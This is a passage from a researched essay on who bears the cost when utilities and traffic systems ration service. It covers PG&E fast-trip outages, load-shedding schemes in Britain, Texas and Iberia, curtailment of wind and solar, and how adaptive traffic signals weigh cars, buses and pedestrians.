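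The rule on advance notice cannot apply unchanged to these outages, because nobody knows when a branch will fall. As a partial substitute, the Public Advocates Office (2023), which represents customers before the commission, proposed at a March 2023 workshop that utilities tell people when coming weather made an outage more likely. The warning would at least prompt people with medical devices to charge the batteries.

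In the CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Ruling Addressing July 12, 2022 Motion* (2023), Alice Reynolds agreed that the programmes needed a closer look but did not open the rule-making track that the parties wanted. Instead, Reynolds sent the subject to a workshop outside the formal proceeding, as part of a wider discussion of reliability. The ruling came seven months after the motion, and a fire season had passed in the meantime.

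Local officials pressed for action at the workshop. According to RCRC, the association of rural counties, a supervisor from El Dorado County spoke for residents who had lost power 20 times in 2022. PG&E had told the counties that its improvements would make each outage much smaller but reduce the number of outages by only 2% a year. In later comments, RCRC (2023) calculated that customers could expect more than 2,200 outages that year.

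RCRC also noted that PG&E and Southern California Edison object to the claim that fast-trip settings cause outages. They are partly right, because something else, such as a branch or a squirrel, causes the fault. But the settings affect how many people lose power and for how long, and the Independent Safety Monitor counts these larger outages as a drawback of the programme.

The commission's web page on fast-trip settings lists the workshop, PG&E's monthly reports and the information that utilities must put in their wildfire plans. The page lists no rules on when a utility may use the settings or what it owes customers who lose power.

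### How many fires the settings prevent

PG&E's published estimates of how much the settings reduce ignitions appear to fall and then partly recover. In November 2021 it reported 80% fewer ignitions on circuits with the settings. PG&E's leaflet *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* (2025) gives a 65% reduction for 2024, and the monitor's 2026 report quotes 69% in one place and 65% in another.

These numbers do not form a trend because each measures something different. The 80% covers twelve weeks in one season and compares them with the average of the previous three years. The 65% covers a whole year, but only days when fire danger was high, and compares them with 2018 to 2020. The 69% uses the same comparison years but also includes newer systems that detect fallen wires and partial losses of voltage. The numbers could differ even if the effect of the original settings stayed constant.

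Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025) made a more careful estimate in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs in the Electric Power Sector*. PG&E had extended the settings to every circuit in its high-risk areas by 2022, so the researchers could not compare lines with and without the settings in the same season. They instead compared days before and after the change, which is valid only if those days were about equally dangerous.

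To find such days, they trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on fires that power lines started between 2015 and 2019. The model estimated each circuit's chance of starting a fire on each day without PG&E's precautions. They had only a limited sample of PG&E's ratings, so they trained another random forest to approximate them and identify the earlier days on which PG&E would have turned the settings on. To help separate the effect of tree work from that of the settings, they also matched circuits that had received extra tree clearance with circuits of almost identical risk that had not.

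Turning on fast-trip settings on a high-risk day reduced a circuit's probability of starting a fire by 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 90%. Extra tree clearance reduced ignitions by 48%, with a much wider interval of 3% to 73%. Across all days, the estimate for fast-trip settings fell to 58%, as expected given that the settings are off for part of the year.

The 82% reduction applies only to fires that start when vegetation touches a line, although these account for 98% of the area burned by fires from PG&E's local network. The interval leaves out error in the model of daily risk. A before-and-after comparison can also attribute to the settings the effects of other improvements made at the same time, although Warner and colleagues adjusted for the main ones. Still, a large effect seems well established, because PG&E also estimates a reduction and even the bottom of the interval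 is a two-thirds reduction.

The settings miss some faults. A wire lying on dry ground, for example, may draw too little current to trip the device. Of 171 ignitions in high-risk areas in 2023 and 2024, 71 happened on circuits with the settings on, and 39 of those involved such weak faults. PG&E has added software that recognises the electrical pattern of a fallen wire. In 2025 this software caused 217 outages, and PG&E judged that 45 of them had probably prevented a fire. Many people might accept that ratio of about five outages for each fire probably prevented, if asked.

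### Burying the lines instead

Burying a line almost eliminates the risk that vegetation will start a fire, and it doesn't require cutting off anyone's power. But it is slow, and it cost PG&E $4.3 million a mile in 2020. The company plans to bury 10,000 miles of line, which could cost customers up to $60 billion.

Warner and colleagues calculated how much of the burial work the faster methods could replace. If PG&E buried its riskiest lines first, fires from the remaining lines would still destroy about 4,500 buildings over 40 years. Fast-trip settings combined with planned shutoffs would reduce losses to about the same level with little or no burial. This would save roughly $30 billion after subtracting the cost of the extra outages. PG&E's customers will see that money only if the company buries fewer miles, but its financial incentives favor burial. The researchers note that regulators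 let utilities earn a return on what they build, and changing settings involves building very little.

The study leaves out deaths, smoke and damage to ecosystems, so it understates the benefit of preventing fires by any method. It prices outages by the value of lost load, with separate values for households, businesses and people with medical devices. The researchers acknowledge that relying on these point estimates has shortcomings.

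Figures in the 2022 motion put the cost of a ten-hour outage at about $42 for a household and $12,600 for a small or medium-sized business. The household figure is a poor measure of the harm in a home where the outage has stopped a ventilator or the only supply of water.

Total cost also doesn't show who bears it. Spending less on burying lines would reduce bills across PG&E's territory, while the outages affect people who live along lines in or near fire country. Those people also benefit most from having fewer fires, so the arrangement is not simply a transfer from them to everyone else. But a household that loses power 20 times in a year bears far more of the burden than a neighbour with the same fire risk whose circuit has fewer outages.

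### People who depend on medical devices or wells

The programme has grown enormously since the pilot, and by 2026 it covered 46,000 miles of line and about two million customers. Filsinger's 2025 report compares the first seven months of each year:

| January to July | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outages | 964 | 731 | 1,108 | 1,186 |
| Customers cut off | 852,179 | 689,082 | 925,215 | 925,505 |
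| Average time without power (minutes) | 181 | 204 | 156 | 141 |
| Outages restored within an hour | 8.9% | 11.8% | 16.8% | 20.5% |
| Reportable fires on lines with the settings on | 17 | 7 | 22 | 10 |

The customer totals appear to count a household each time it loses power, since they equal the number of outages multiplied by the average outage size. Outages became shorter and smaller between 2023 and 2025, partly because PG&E installed hundreds of switches that isolate a fault to a shorter stretch of line. They also became more frequent, and Filsinger attributes the high count in 2025 to the fire season starting early.

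For someone who needs powered medical equipment, having a working battery at home matters more than how often or how long the power goes out. PG&E's best figures on this group are from 2021, when the pilot circuits supplied 20,062 customers in Medical Baseline, its programme for people with medical needs, and another 730 who had registered as vulnerable. By early November, 13,914 of these customers had lost power at least once. Only 14% of those affected had taken part in the company's battery, generator and storage schemes.

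PG&E calls these lists the closest proxy it has for people who need electricity to stay alive. They include some people who don't depend on a machine, and they miss anyone who qualifies but never enrolled. The monthly reports must include the number of medical customers each outage affected. For one outage of about 24 hours in El Dorado County in September 2021, PG&E reported that 171 of the 3,005 customers were on life support. Filsinger's 2025 table shows how quickly PG&E restored power, but not how many people with medical needs were without it.

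People with private wells lose their water when they lose power. Lookout, a local news site, reports that county supervisor McPherson complained to the commission about wells and medical equipment before Batjer wrote the October letter. The 2022 motion describes a 71-year-old woman in the Santa Cruz Mountains who had to carry buckets of water home after an outage disabled the well. In Butte County, a customer trying to run a generator during an outage started a fire.

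Batjer's letter ordered PG&E to report how many well users each outage affected. PG&E replied that its customer databases did not hold this information, except for people who had applied for a generator rebate because they relied on a well. PG&E's *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026) for July, nearly five years later, gives the same explanation. Since February 2022 the reports have counted well users who received the rebate, but these people already have some protection. PG&E already lets customers register a serious medical condition, and it could ask about wells in the same way.

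The evidence supports keeping the settings, because they prevent most of the fires they target and one large wildfire can do more harm than many outages. But it does not support leaving the people at greatest risk to find their own backup power. PG&E installed 1,446 batteries for customers affected by the settings in 2024 and planned about 1,500 more in 2025. Even if a suitable battery cost $10,000, equipping all 20,062 Medical Baseline customers on the pilot circuits would cost about $200 million, less than 1% of the $30 billion that Warner and colleagues estimate PG&E could save on burying lines. The programme now covers many more circuits, so the full cost would be higher, but nobody can calculate it until PG&E counts the people who need batteries.

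## Who is cut when the grid runs short

A fast-trip device cuts off whoever lives along the line where the fault happened. A power shortage isn't caused by a fault on one line, so somebody has to choose who loses power. Network companies mostly make that choice long beforehand, when they decide which feeders to disconnect and in what order. Relays or control-room staff then carry it out. Wind farms and homes with solar panels face a related problem when they produce more power than the wires can carry.

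### From a falling frequency to a dark street

Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz, and the operator normally keeps the frequency within 0.2 hertz of that. If a sudden loss of generation is too large for the governors and reserves to offset, an automatic scheme called Low Frequency Demand Disconnection disconnects some customers. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by a committee of government, the regulator and industry, gives the clearest description of the scheme.

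The local network companies install the relays and set each one to trip at a particular frequency. When the grid's frequency falls to that level, every home and business on the feeders behind the relay loses power, without anyone in a control room approving it. If the cut is large enough, the frequency stops falling and the relays set to lower frequencies do not trip. Otherwise the next of the nine blocks of customers loses power.

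| Frequency (hertz) | England and Wales: share of demand cut | Running total | Southern Scotland | Northern Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.80 | 5% | 5% | – | – |
| 48.75 | 5% | 10% | – | – |
| 48.70 | 10% | 20% | – | – |
| 48.60 | 7.5% | 27.5% | – | 10% |
| 48.50 | 7.5% | 35% | 10% | – |
| 48.40 | 7.5% | 42.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 48.20 | 7.5% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 48.00 | 5% | 55% | 10% | 10% |
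| 47.80 | 5% | 60% | – | – |

The relays are fixed-rule controllers, and the table contains most of the value choices. If the frequency fell to 48.7 hertz and stopped there, England and Wales would lose a fifth of their demand and Scotland would lose none. Under the rules, each block within a company's area should come evenly from different supply points as far as is practical, which spreads the loss geographically, regardless of who needs power most.

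In April 2007 the industry raised the bottom of the scale from 47.0 to 47.8 hertz, after a technical panel worried that the later blocks would be cut too slowly to save the grid in an extreme event. Cutting more customers sooner to avoid a total collapse is probably right, but few of the people affected will have heard of the change.

### Outages that operators order

When a shortage develops over hours, operators can act before the relays do. The grid operator works out how many megawatts it must shed and gives each network company a share. Company staff then disconnect feeders by opening switches remotely, and they can skip any feeder they know to be important. After a while they restore the disconnected feeders and cut others, which keeps each outage short.

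Rotation works only if the company has more feeders it can cut than it needs to keep off. Imagine a company with 100 equal feeders that exempts 40 because they supply hospitals, police stations or waterworks. If it has to keep 20 feeders off, each of the other 60 is off for a third of the time. If it has to keep 60 off, they all stay off until the shortage ends. Every exemption therefore lengthens outages on the other feeders. It also protects everyone who shares the exempt feeder, whether or not they need protecting.

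The two methods can also interfere with each other. Relays cannot shed a feeder that staff have already switched off, so a company that uses the same feeders for both has less automatic protection left when the grid is weakest. If it reserves some feeders for the relays, fewer remain to share the rotating outages.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 4:52 on a Friday afternoon, lightning struck a transmission line in Cambridgeshire. Lightning often hits the grid and rarely causes much trouble, but after this strike the steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station shut down, the Hornsea-1 offshore wind farm dropped from 799 megawatts to 62, and many small generators on local networks disconnected automatically. Together these losses came to at least 2,000 megawatts. The operator was holding enough backup to cover 1,000 megawatts, the size of the largest single source on the grid.

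The backup briefly held the frequency at 49.1 hertz. Then one of Little Barford's gas turbines also stopped, the frequency fell to 48.8, and the first block of relays opened, disconnecting about 900 megawatts of demand. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* reports that this cut off 1.1 million customers 80 seconds after the lightning strike. The frequency was back to normal within five minutes of the strike, and all customers had power again within 45 minutes.

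This was a success by the scheme's standard, since the frequency stopped falling and eight of the nine blocks stayed connected. But the relays removed only about 4% of demand instead of the planned 5%. E3C gives several possible reasons, including that the 5% was based on peak demand in a cold spell and that the frequency may not have stayed low long enough to open every relay.

The most troubling reason is that feeders now connect generators as well as customers. Simulations by the system operator suggest that about 550 megawatts of local generation also disconnected at this point, most likely because of the relays. If so, the relays cut off 900 megawatts of demand but reduced the shortage by only about 350. On a sunny afternoon, some feeders produce more solar power than their customers use, and cutting one of those would make the shortage worse. A list of feeders to cut can therefore become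 outdated as more solar panels are installed.

A simpler error occurred in Scotland, where customers should not have lost power until the frequency fell to 48.6 hertz in the north or 48.5 in the south. SP Distribution, a network company there, had a wrong setting on its relays and cut 22 megawatts at 48.8. The amount was small, but apparently nobody caught the mistake before customers lost power. The company has since corrected the setting.

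Several essential sites also lost power. It matters how, because the relays were responsible for only some of the disruption.

| Service | Disconnected by the relays | Disrupted in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Two | Two, by their own safety systems |
| Water | One treatment works | One treatment works, by its own safety system; low pressure for 3,000 customers after pumps failed to switch to backup power |
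| Airports | Newcastle | One other, where an internal fault disrupted services such as check-in for about 50 minutes |
| Rail | Supplies to the Wirral line, three London stations and two signalling sites | Thameslink trains that shut themselves down |
| Industry | None reported | An oil refinery and a chemicals plant, by their own safety systems |

All four hospitals switched to backup power. The worst public disruption came from the Thameslink trains, whose software reacted too protectively to the drop in frequency, so even a perfect list of protected feeders would not have kept them moving. Engineers had to restart some of them by hand. The rail industry cancelled 371 services, cut short or partly cancelled 220 more and delayed 873. The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the energy regulator Ofgem, also attributes disruption at other services to their own safety systems or backup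 supplies.

The Grid Code, Britain's technical rulebook for the transmission system, did not require network companies to protect the hospitals, the airport or any other group of customers, and there was no agreed definition of an essential service. Companies had some discretion over whom to disconnect, but the layout of the wires limited it. E3C called for a definition by the end of March 2020 and for a fundamental review of the scheme.

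Its report also raises the question of whether to buy more backup. Reserve and frequency response cost the operator more than £270 million in 2018/19, which customers paid through their bills. Losses like this one had happened only once before in 25 years, so a 45-minute outage every decade or two may well be cheaper than a much larger reserve. But everyone who pays a bill shares the saving, while the outage falls on the people whose feeders are in the first block, and they will be the same people each time unless the companies change the relay settings between events.

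### Texas, February 2021

According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a winter storm left ERCOT with an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation out of service for more than two consecutive days. That was nearly half of the highest winter demand ERCOT had ever recorded. The grid's frequency fell to about 59.3 hertz, close to the level at which the first block of customers is disconnected automatically, before cuts ordered by operators brought it back up.

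FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) found that those cuts varied between 10,000 and 20,000 megawatts on 15 and 16 February. The blackouts reached more than 4.5 million Texans and lasted up to four days for some, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. These were supposed to be rolling blackouts, but outages this long can be expected when exemptions leave too few feeders to share such a large cut. Frozen and broken local equipment will also have caused some of the long outages.

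The inquiry's most important finding about the lists was that most of the natural gas production and processing facilities FERC surveyed had no protection from load shedding, because nobody had identified them as critical. Many Texas power stations burn gas, and the equipment that extracts and processes it often runs on electricity. When network companies cut feeders to save the grid, they cut power to some of the sites that supplied the power stations with fuel. Gas production fell, which could only deepen the shortage that the cuts were meant to relieve.

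Load shedding only partly caused the fall in gas production, because the cold also reduced it. FERC could not say how much each contributed, because the two kinds of outage overlapped and so many gas sites were missing from the records. But NBC DFW, a local broadcaster, reports that the federal inquiry ranked the gas shortage as the second leading cause of the power station outages, so load shedding's effect would be serious even if it caused only a modest part of the shortage. The inquiry recommended more steps to stop forced outages from cutting off gas suppliers.

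The omission differs from the one in Britain. Texas already had a category of critical customers, but someone had to identify the sites that belonged in it. Utilities may not know what a meter on a rural feeder supplies, and a gas company has little reason to think about the list until a storm arrives. The error didn't show in normal operation, but it took effect within hours of the first cuts.

Texas has since made the procedures somewhat easier to find. *Your rights as a consumer*, a page from the electricity retailer Constellation, describes a rule requiring each network company to give retailers a web address for its load-shedding procedures. A household trying to predict its chances of being cut off would also need to know which feeder it is on and whether that feeder is exempt.

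### Outages by income and race

*Frozen Out in Texas* (Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) compares satellite images of night-time lights before and during the Texas storm and matches the areas that went dark with census data to estimate who lost power. Areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to suffer a blackout as predominantly white areas.

In *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm of 2021*, Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022) inferred power outages in Harris County, which includes Houston, from changes in mobile device activity. They found that outages were more extensive and lasted longer in low-income and minority areas.

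Both methods measure outages indirectly. A satellite passes at a particular time of night, and clouds or snow can distort what it records. Phone activity also drops when people leave a cold house to stay with relatives. More importantly, neither method can distinguish a feeder that an operator switched off from one that failed in the ice, so the results show who lost power but do not isolate the effect of the disconnection lists.

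The lists could produce such a pattern even if no one considered race. Hospitals, government offices and other exempt sites cluster in some districts, and their neighbours keep power too. Older wires in poorer districts would have a similar effect because they would fail more often. Utilities could settle much of the question by publishing, for each feeder, whether it was exempt, when staff cut it and when they restored it. Two independent kinds of data suggest the same pattern, which is reason enough to ask for those records.

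### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Automatic load shedding operated during the Iberian blackout but did not prevent it. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, summarises the official investigation. ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts included regulators, and its leaders came from operators in countries the blackout did not affect.

The trouble began with voltage, which is separate from frequency. Voltage is like pressure in a water pipe, and it can be too high in one region even when generation and demand are in balance. Generators can lower it by absorbing reactive power, the power that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. But protective devices disconnect generators when the voltage gets too high. A disconnected generator stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and the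 next generator disconnects.

According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), 355 megawatts of generation disconnected around Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across several provinces a second later. By 12:33:19, the frequency was falling and the peninsula's grid was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

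As the frequency fell, the load-shedding schemes in both countries cut off customers as designed. ENTSO-E concludes that they could not stop the blackout because its cause was overvoltage. The relays respond to a shortage of generation by removing demand, which does not lower the voltage. Removing demand may well have raised it, since lightly loaded lines push voltage up and the panel names lighter loading among the causes of the collapse.

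According to the trade site Digital Substation, Spain lost all of its demand, 25,638 megawatts, and Portugal lost all of its 5,900, and restoration took about 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. Any order of priority in the disconnection lists therefore made no difference. The panel recommends updating the defence plans to deal with fast changes in voltage. Its evidence includes data from one inverter company showing that generators below one megawatt, such as household solar panels, disconnected as the voltage rose.

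### Sharing cuts among generators

Curtailment also requires deciding who bears the loss, but nobody loses power, and the loss is usually money. Suppose three wind farms, each producing 10 megawatts, share a line that can carry 18. Together they have to cut 12 megawatts.

Under a last-in-first-out rule, the newest wind farm cuts its full output of 10 megawatts, the middle one cuts 2 and the oldest cuts none. Under equal shares, each cuts 4. In both cases the line is full and the total loss is 12 megawatts, so the choice of rule affects only how the loss is divided among the farms.

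The case for last-in-first-out is that it protects existing wind farms when new ones connect. If a fourth 10-megawatt farm connects and the total cut rises to 22 megawatts, the newcomer loses 10 and the other three lose the same as before. Under equal shares, each farm loses 5.5 megawatts, so the existing owners are worse off because of somebody else's project. Banks lend against a forecast of a wind farm's income, and that forecast is more reliable when later arrivals cannot change it.

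The objection to this rule is that it can leave a newcomer with a connection it can hardly use. If the fourth wind farm has to shut down every windy day, nobody will build it, even if it would be the cheapest of the four. The rule also favors early applicants, which tend to be large developers rather than village cooperatives.

As with the two feeders, "equal" has to be defined. If one of the three wind farms produces only 4 megawatts, the total cut is 6 megawatts. Cutting equal amounts takes 2 megawatts from each farm, which is half of the small farm's output and a fifth of each of the others', while cutting equal percentages takes a quarter of each farm's output.

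Another option is to cut whichever generator relieves the line most per megawatt cut. Suppose cutting a megawatt at one site relieves the line by a megawatt, while cutting a megawatt at a more distant site relieves it by only half a megawatt. To free up 5 megawatts on the line, the operator could cut 5 at the first site, or about 3.3 at each site, for a total of 6.7. Sharing the cut equally wastes an extra 1.7 megawatts of wind power, but if only the first site is cut, its owner bears the whole loss unless somebody compensates it.

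British grid operators have tried more than one of these rules. On Orkney, where wind farms can produce more power than the cables to the mainland can carry, an automated scheme has used last-in-first-out since 2009, cutting the newest generators first. In its Flexible Plug and Play trial in Cambridgeshire, UK Power Networks shared cuts proportionally and capped how much generation could join the scheme. The cap addresses the main worry about proportional sharing, because investors can work out the worst-case cuts in advance.

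Since April 2023, British rules have also limited how much a local network company can curtail a new customer that accepts a flexible connection. The company and the customer agree on a limit and an end date, and the company has to pay for curtailment beyond the limit. This seems to protect customers better than either sharing rule alone, because it gives the company a reason to reinforce the line. With only a sharing rule, the company can pass the cost of a full line to the generators indefinitely.

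### Limits on home solar

Australia has so many rooftop solar panels that the same problem now arises on suburban streets. At midday, homes export more than the local wires and transformer can take, and the voltage rises. Network companies traditionally gave each home a fixed export limit. Early adopters used up the capacity, so the companies offered later applicants very little or nothing, which was in effect a last-in-first-out rule for households.

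A fixed export limit has to be low enough for the worst hour of the year. Suppose a street of ten solar homes can export 15 kilowatts in total at noon on a mild spring Sunday, when hardly anyone is using power, and 100 kilowatts at most other times. A fixed limit would hold each home to 1.5 kilowatts all year. A flexible limit lets each home export 10 kilowatts and drops only when the local network can't take that much. The network company calculates the limit every few minutes from a model of the local network and sends it to each home's inverter, the device that connects the panels to the grid, which applies it automatically.

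In 2021, SA Power Networks, which runs the local network in South Australia, began offering new solar customers in congested areas a choice between a fixed export limit of 1.5 kilowatts and a flexible one of between 1.5 and 10. The company expected the full 10 kilowatts to be available about 98% of the time. The flexible limit is a far better offer for almost any household, though an average across customers can hide a few streets where the limit is low much more often. If an inverter loses its internet connection, it drops back to 1.5 kilowatts, so a home with poor internet access benefits less from the scheme.

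The company still has to decide how to divide the street's export capacity when there isn't enough for every home. It could give each home the same limit, set limits in proportion to the size of each system, or seek the largest total export. The last option penalises people for their address, even though it sounds the most efficient, because exports from the far end of a street raise the voltage more than exports from next to the transformer. In a simple example, each kilowatt from a near home uses one unit of the available voltage margin, each kilowatt from a far home uses two, and the margin is 12 units.

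| Rule | Near home | Far home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same limit for both | 4 kW | 4 kW | 8 kW |
| Largest total export | 10 kW | 1 kW | 11 kW |

The far home loses three-quarters of its exports so that the street as a whole can export three more kilowatts. Equal limits look like the better rule for households, because nobody chose a house with export limits in mind and the sums involved are small. Limits in proportion to system size would favour people who could afford more panels.

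Flexible limits leave the old priorities in place, because homes that already have a generous fixed limit generally keep it, and only newer customers' limits vary. In 2021, however, Australia's rule-maker restricted network companies from imposing a permanent export limit of zero on small customers, which gives newer customers some protection.

### Texas legislates for large customers

In most of these cases, engineers and network companies decided whose power would be cut. Texas has moved part of that decision to its legislature. The immediate reason was the growth of data centres, some of which use as much power as a city. They often connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines, so switching off neighbourhood feeders does not cut their power. According to Utility Dive, an executive at the power company NRG recalled that homes lost power in the 2021 storm while nearby industrial sites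 kept running.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in June 2025, requires utilities to have a procedure and the equipment to curtail their transmission-voltage customers during load shedding, but only those that connect after 31 December 2025. It exempts critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. More gas might have kept flowing in 2021 if the critical natural gas category had been in use then.

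The law's section on load shedding makes it possible to cut power to new data centres along with everyone else, and says utilities should coordinate the cuts with them where feasible. It doesn't require data centres to lose power before homes do, although it is sometimes read that way.

Other parts of the law come closer to setting an order for cuts. ERCOT must create a service that pays customers of at least 75 megawatts to reduce demand ahead of an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. If the emergency comes and ERCOT has used up its available market services, apart from those that respond to frequency, it may require certain large customers to run their backup generators or cut their demand. This power covers new or expanded sites above a size threshold, normally 75 megawatts, whose backup generators can meet at least half their needs. So paid volunteers go first, and ERCOT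 can then decide whether to call on sites with their own backup.

That order is easy to defend, since a data centre with working generators loses much less from a disconnection than a family that loses its heating. The cut-off date is harder to defend, because a data centre that connected in 2025 is exempt from the load-shedding requirement while an identical one that connected in 2026 is not. As with the wind farms, latecomers bear the burden because existing owners invested under different rules.

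On 23 July 2026, in one of the first major tests of the law, the state's utility commission approved a plan for a data centre, Crusoe Load Two, to share a site with the Goodnight wind farm. Utility Dive reports that the data centre must be able to shed its whole load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, with a physical breaker to disconnect it if necessary. It gets no compensation for these cuts and cannot join any of the paid schemes for reducing demand, according to the law firm White & Case. ERCOT must give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", a concession the companies had asked for.

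Large customers that can disconnect on request reduce the need for rotating outages. A thirty-minute response would have been quick enough for much of the Texas emergency of 2021, which went on for days, but useless in Britain in 2019, when the relays had finished disconnecting customers 80 seconds after the lightning strike. Large customers can replace those automatic relays only if they have relays of their own.

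The wider rules are still changing. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused new data centre connections while the state audits a queue of requests totalling 474 gigawatts, several times ERCOT's record demand. In September the commission adopted its connection standards for large customers. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and gave projects more time to start drawing power.

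Anyone can read the Texas law, see who voted for it and campaign to change it, which is an advantage over the British relay table. But the law covers only a small number of very large customers. When cutting power to them is not enough, the network companies turn to their feeder lists, and the law lets the companies decide the order of homes on those lists.

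## How traffic signals divide time between road users

A traffic signal usually delays each person by a few seconds or a minute, which is far less disruptive than a power cut, but signals delay nearly everyone who uses a street, all day. Under adaptive signal control, a driver's or pedestrian's wait depends on what the sensors detect and how the software scores it.

### From a detector to the next green

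Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) developed SCOOT, an optimiser that is one of the two most widely used adaptive systems. *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (DETR, 1999), a government leaflet, explains how it works.

Detectors, usually wire loops under the road surface, sit at the upstream end of each approach, well before the stop line. When a vehicle passes over one, the software adds it to a profile of how traffic arrives during the signal cycle. The software uses these profiles to predict the delays and stops that a small change in timing would cause. It then moves the change of lights slightly earlier, slightly later or not at all, sends the instruction to the junction and starts again with new measurements. Three separate routines do this:

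| What the routine adjusts | How often | Size of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Split (each movement's share of the cycle) | At every change of lights | 1 to 4 seconds |
| Offset (the delay between neighbouring greens) | Once per cycle | 4 seconds |
| Cycle length | Every 5 minutes, or every 2.5 when it is rising fast | 4, 8 or 16 seconds |

The changes are small because larger ones often disrupted traffic. Earlier systems responded to traffic by switching between whole timing plans, and they did worse than a simple timetable.

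DETR estimated that SCOOT reduces vehicle delay by about 12% compared with an up-to-date fixed plan and by 20% compared with a typical one. The second figure is higher because fixed plans go out of date as traffic patterns change. Jackman and Hutt (2011), in *Provision for all*, report before-and-after studies at newly converted London junctions that found 12.5% less delay and 4.6% fewer stops. Jackman and Hutt both worked for TRL, which has an interest in the system's success, but the benefit to drivers is probably real.

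### What SCOOT and SCATS try to reduce

SCOOT's score combines predicted vehicle delays and stops, and originally had no term for pedestrians. Jackman and Hutt write that pedestrians "have not been considered at all in the calculations", and that the software ran the pedestrian stage at whatever point in the cycle delayed vehicles least.

Pedestrians are also worse off when traffic grows. SCOOT lengthens the signal cycle, normally at every junction in a region, to keep the region's busiest junction at no more than 90% of its capacity. If a crossing shows a ten-second walk signal once per cycle, someone who arrives at a random moment waits about 21 seconds on average with a 60-second cycle and about 50 seconds with a 120-second cycle. The longer wait results from a target for vehicles, so it can happen without anyone deciding that pedestrians should wait longer.

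SCATS, the other widely used system, comes from Sydney and has detectors at the stop line. Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *FairSCOSCA*, describe its main measure, the degree of saturation:

degree of saturation = (green time − wasted green time) / green time

Wasted green is the time the detector is empty during a green, minus the normal gaps between moving vehicles. If a green lasts 40 seconds, the detector is empty for 22 of them, and 12 cars pass with a normal gap of one second each, then 10 seconds were wasted. The saturation, or the share of the green that was used, is 75%. The phase with the highest saturation gets more green in the next cycle, and the others get less.

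The exact methods behind SCOOT and SCATS are trade secrets, so Riehl and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of both systems from published descriptions. Residents of the more than 500 cities that use either system can therefore learn roughly what their signals are designed to achieve, but they can't check the formula.

Riehl and colleagues argue that focusing only on efficiency systematically penalises side roads, which carry fewer vehicles. They propose two changes. One adds a penalty based on the total time that vehicles on the other approaches have been waiting. This penalty grows exponentially, so very long waits matter most. The other change ends a green light early when a vehicle at a red light would otherwise face a long wait. In a simulation of five junctions in Esslingen, Germany, these changes reduced excessive waits and narrowed the gap between main and side roads without reducing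 overall efficiency. The simulation included only cars, motorcycles, trucks and buses, so the result concerns fairness among vehicles.

### Settings for buses, pedestrians and cyclists

A city that buys SCOOT can change its original priorities. Engineers can give extra weight to chosen roads, such as those with many buses. They can also use "gating", which holds traffic back on the approaches to a sensitive area once a critical road fills up. DETR reports that gating stopped the one-way system in Kingston town centre from locking up. Gating moves the queue elsewhere, though, and people who live beside the new queue may well object.

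For an approaching bus, SCOOT can extend the current green, bring the next one forward or skip another road's turn. It does so only while the junction stays below a saturation limit that the authority sets. Bus priority therefore helps least at busy junctions, where buses need it most. Jackman and Hutt report that it can cut bus delay by as much as 50% at quiet junctions but by only 5 to 10% at busy ones. Most of the delay caused by skipping a turn falls on the side road that loses it. In London's trials, engineers avoided skipping pedestrian stages.

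The authority can also give each bus a priority level from 0 to 6, depending on how late it is. In TRL's simulations, giving priority to every bus reduced average journey times the most, which favours passengers already on board. Giving it only to late buses did more for passengers still at the stop, because services became more regular and waits were shorter.

In 2010 TRL added a pedestrian priority setting for junctions. The authority can define up to four priority levels, each of which adds some seconds to the walk signal and raises the saturation limit for vehicles. The limit must rise because the software would otherwise lengthen the cycle to make up for the lost vehicle green time, and pedestrians would wait longer to cross.

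Jackman and Hutt say that London had used the pedestrian setting by 2011, but not widely. JCT Consultancy's *Saving time for bus*, a later presentation by staff of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, lists a pedestrian version of SCOOT at seven locations, although London had thousands of signals under SCOOT. It also lists a cycle version that reduced delay by about 6% for cyclists on separate tracks. The current brochure, TRL Software's *Intelligent urban traffic control for a multi-modal, connected future* (2026), advertises priority for buses, pedestrians and cyclists that authorities can change as their policies change, so software limits are now a weak reason for not giving these groups priority.

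### Twelve cars and one bus

Suppose 12 cars carrying 16 people are waiting on one road, and a bus carrying 40 people is waiting on the crossing road. The cars need 24 seconds of green to clear the junction and the bus needs 6. Leaving out the yellow and all-red time, the bus waits 24 seconds if the cars go first, and the cars wait 6 seconds if the bus goes first.

| What the formula counts | Delay if the cars go first | Delay if the bus goes first | Who goes first |
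|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1 × 24 = 24 vehicle-seconds | 12 × 6 = 72 vehicle-seconds | The cars |
| People | 40 × 24 = 960 person-seconds | 16 × 6 = 96 person-seconds | The bus |

An optimiser that counts vehicles sends the cars first, although people then wait ten times as long in total as they would if the bus went first. The city could keep counting vehicles but give the bus extra weight. Any weight above 3 sends the bus first, because 3 × 24 = 72. Counting people is equivalent to a weight of 30, since the bus carries 30 times as many people as the average car. With a weight of 5, the bus goes first, but each passenger still counts for a sixth as much as a car occupant.

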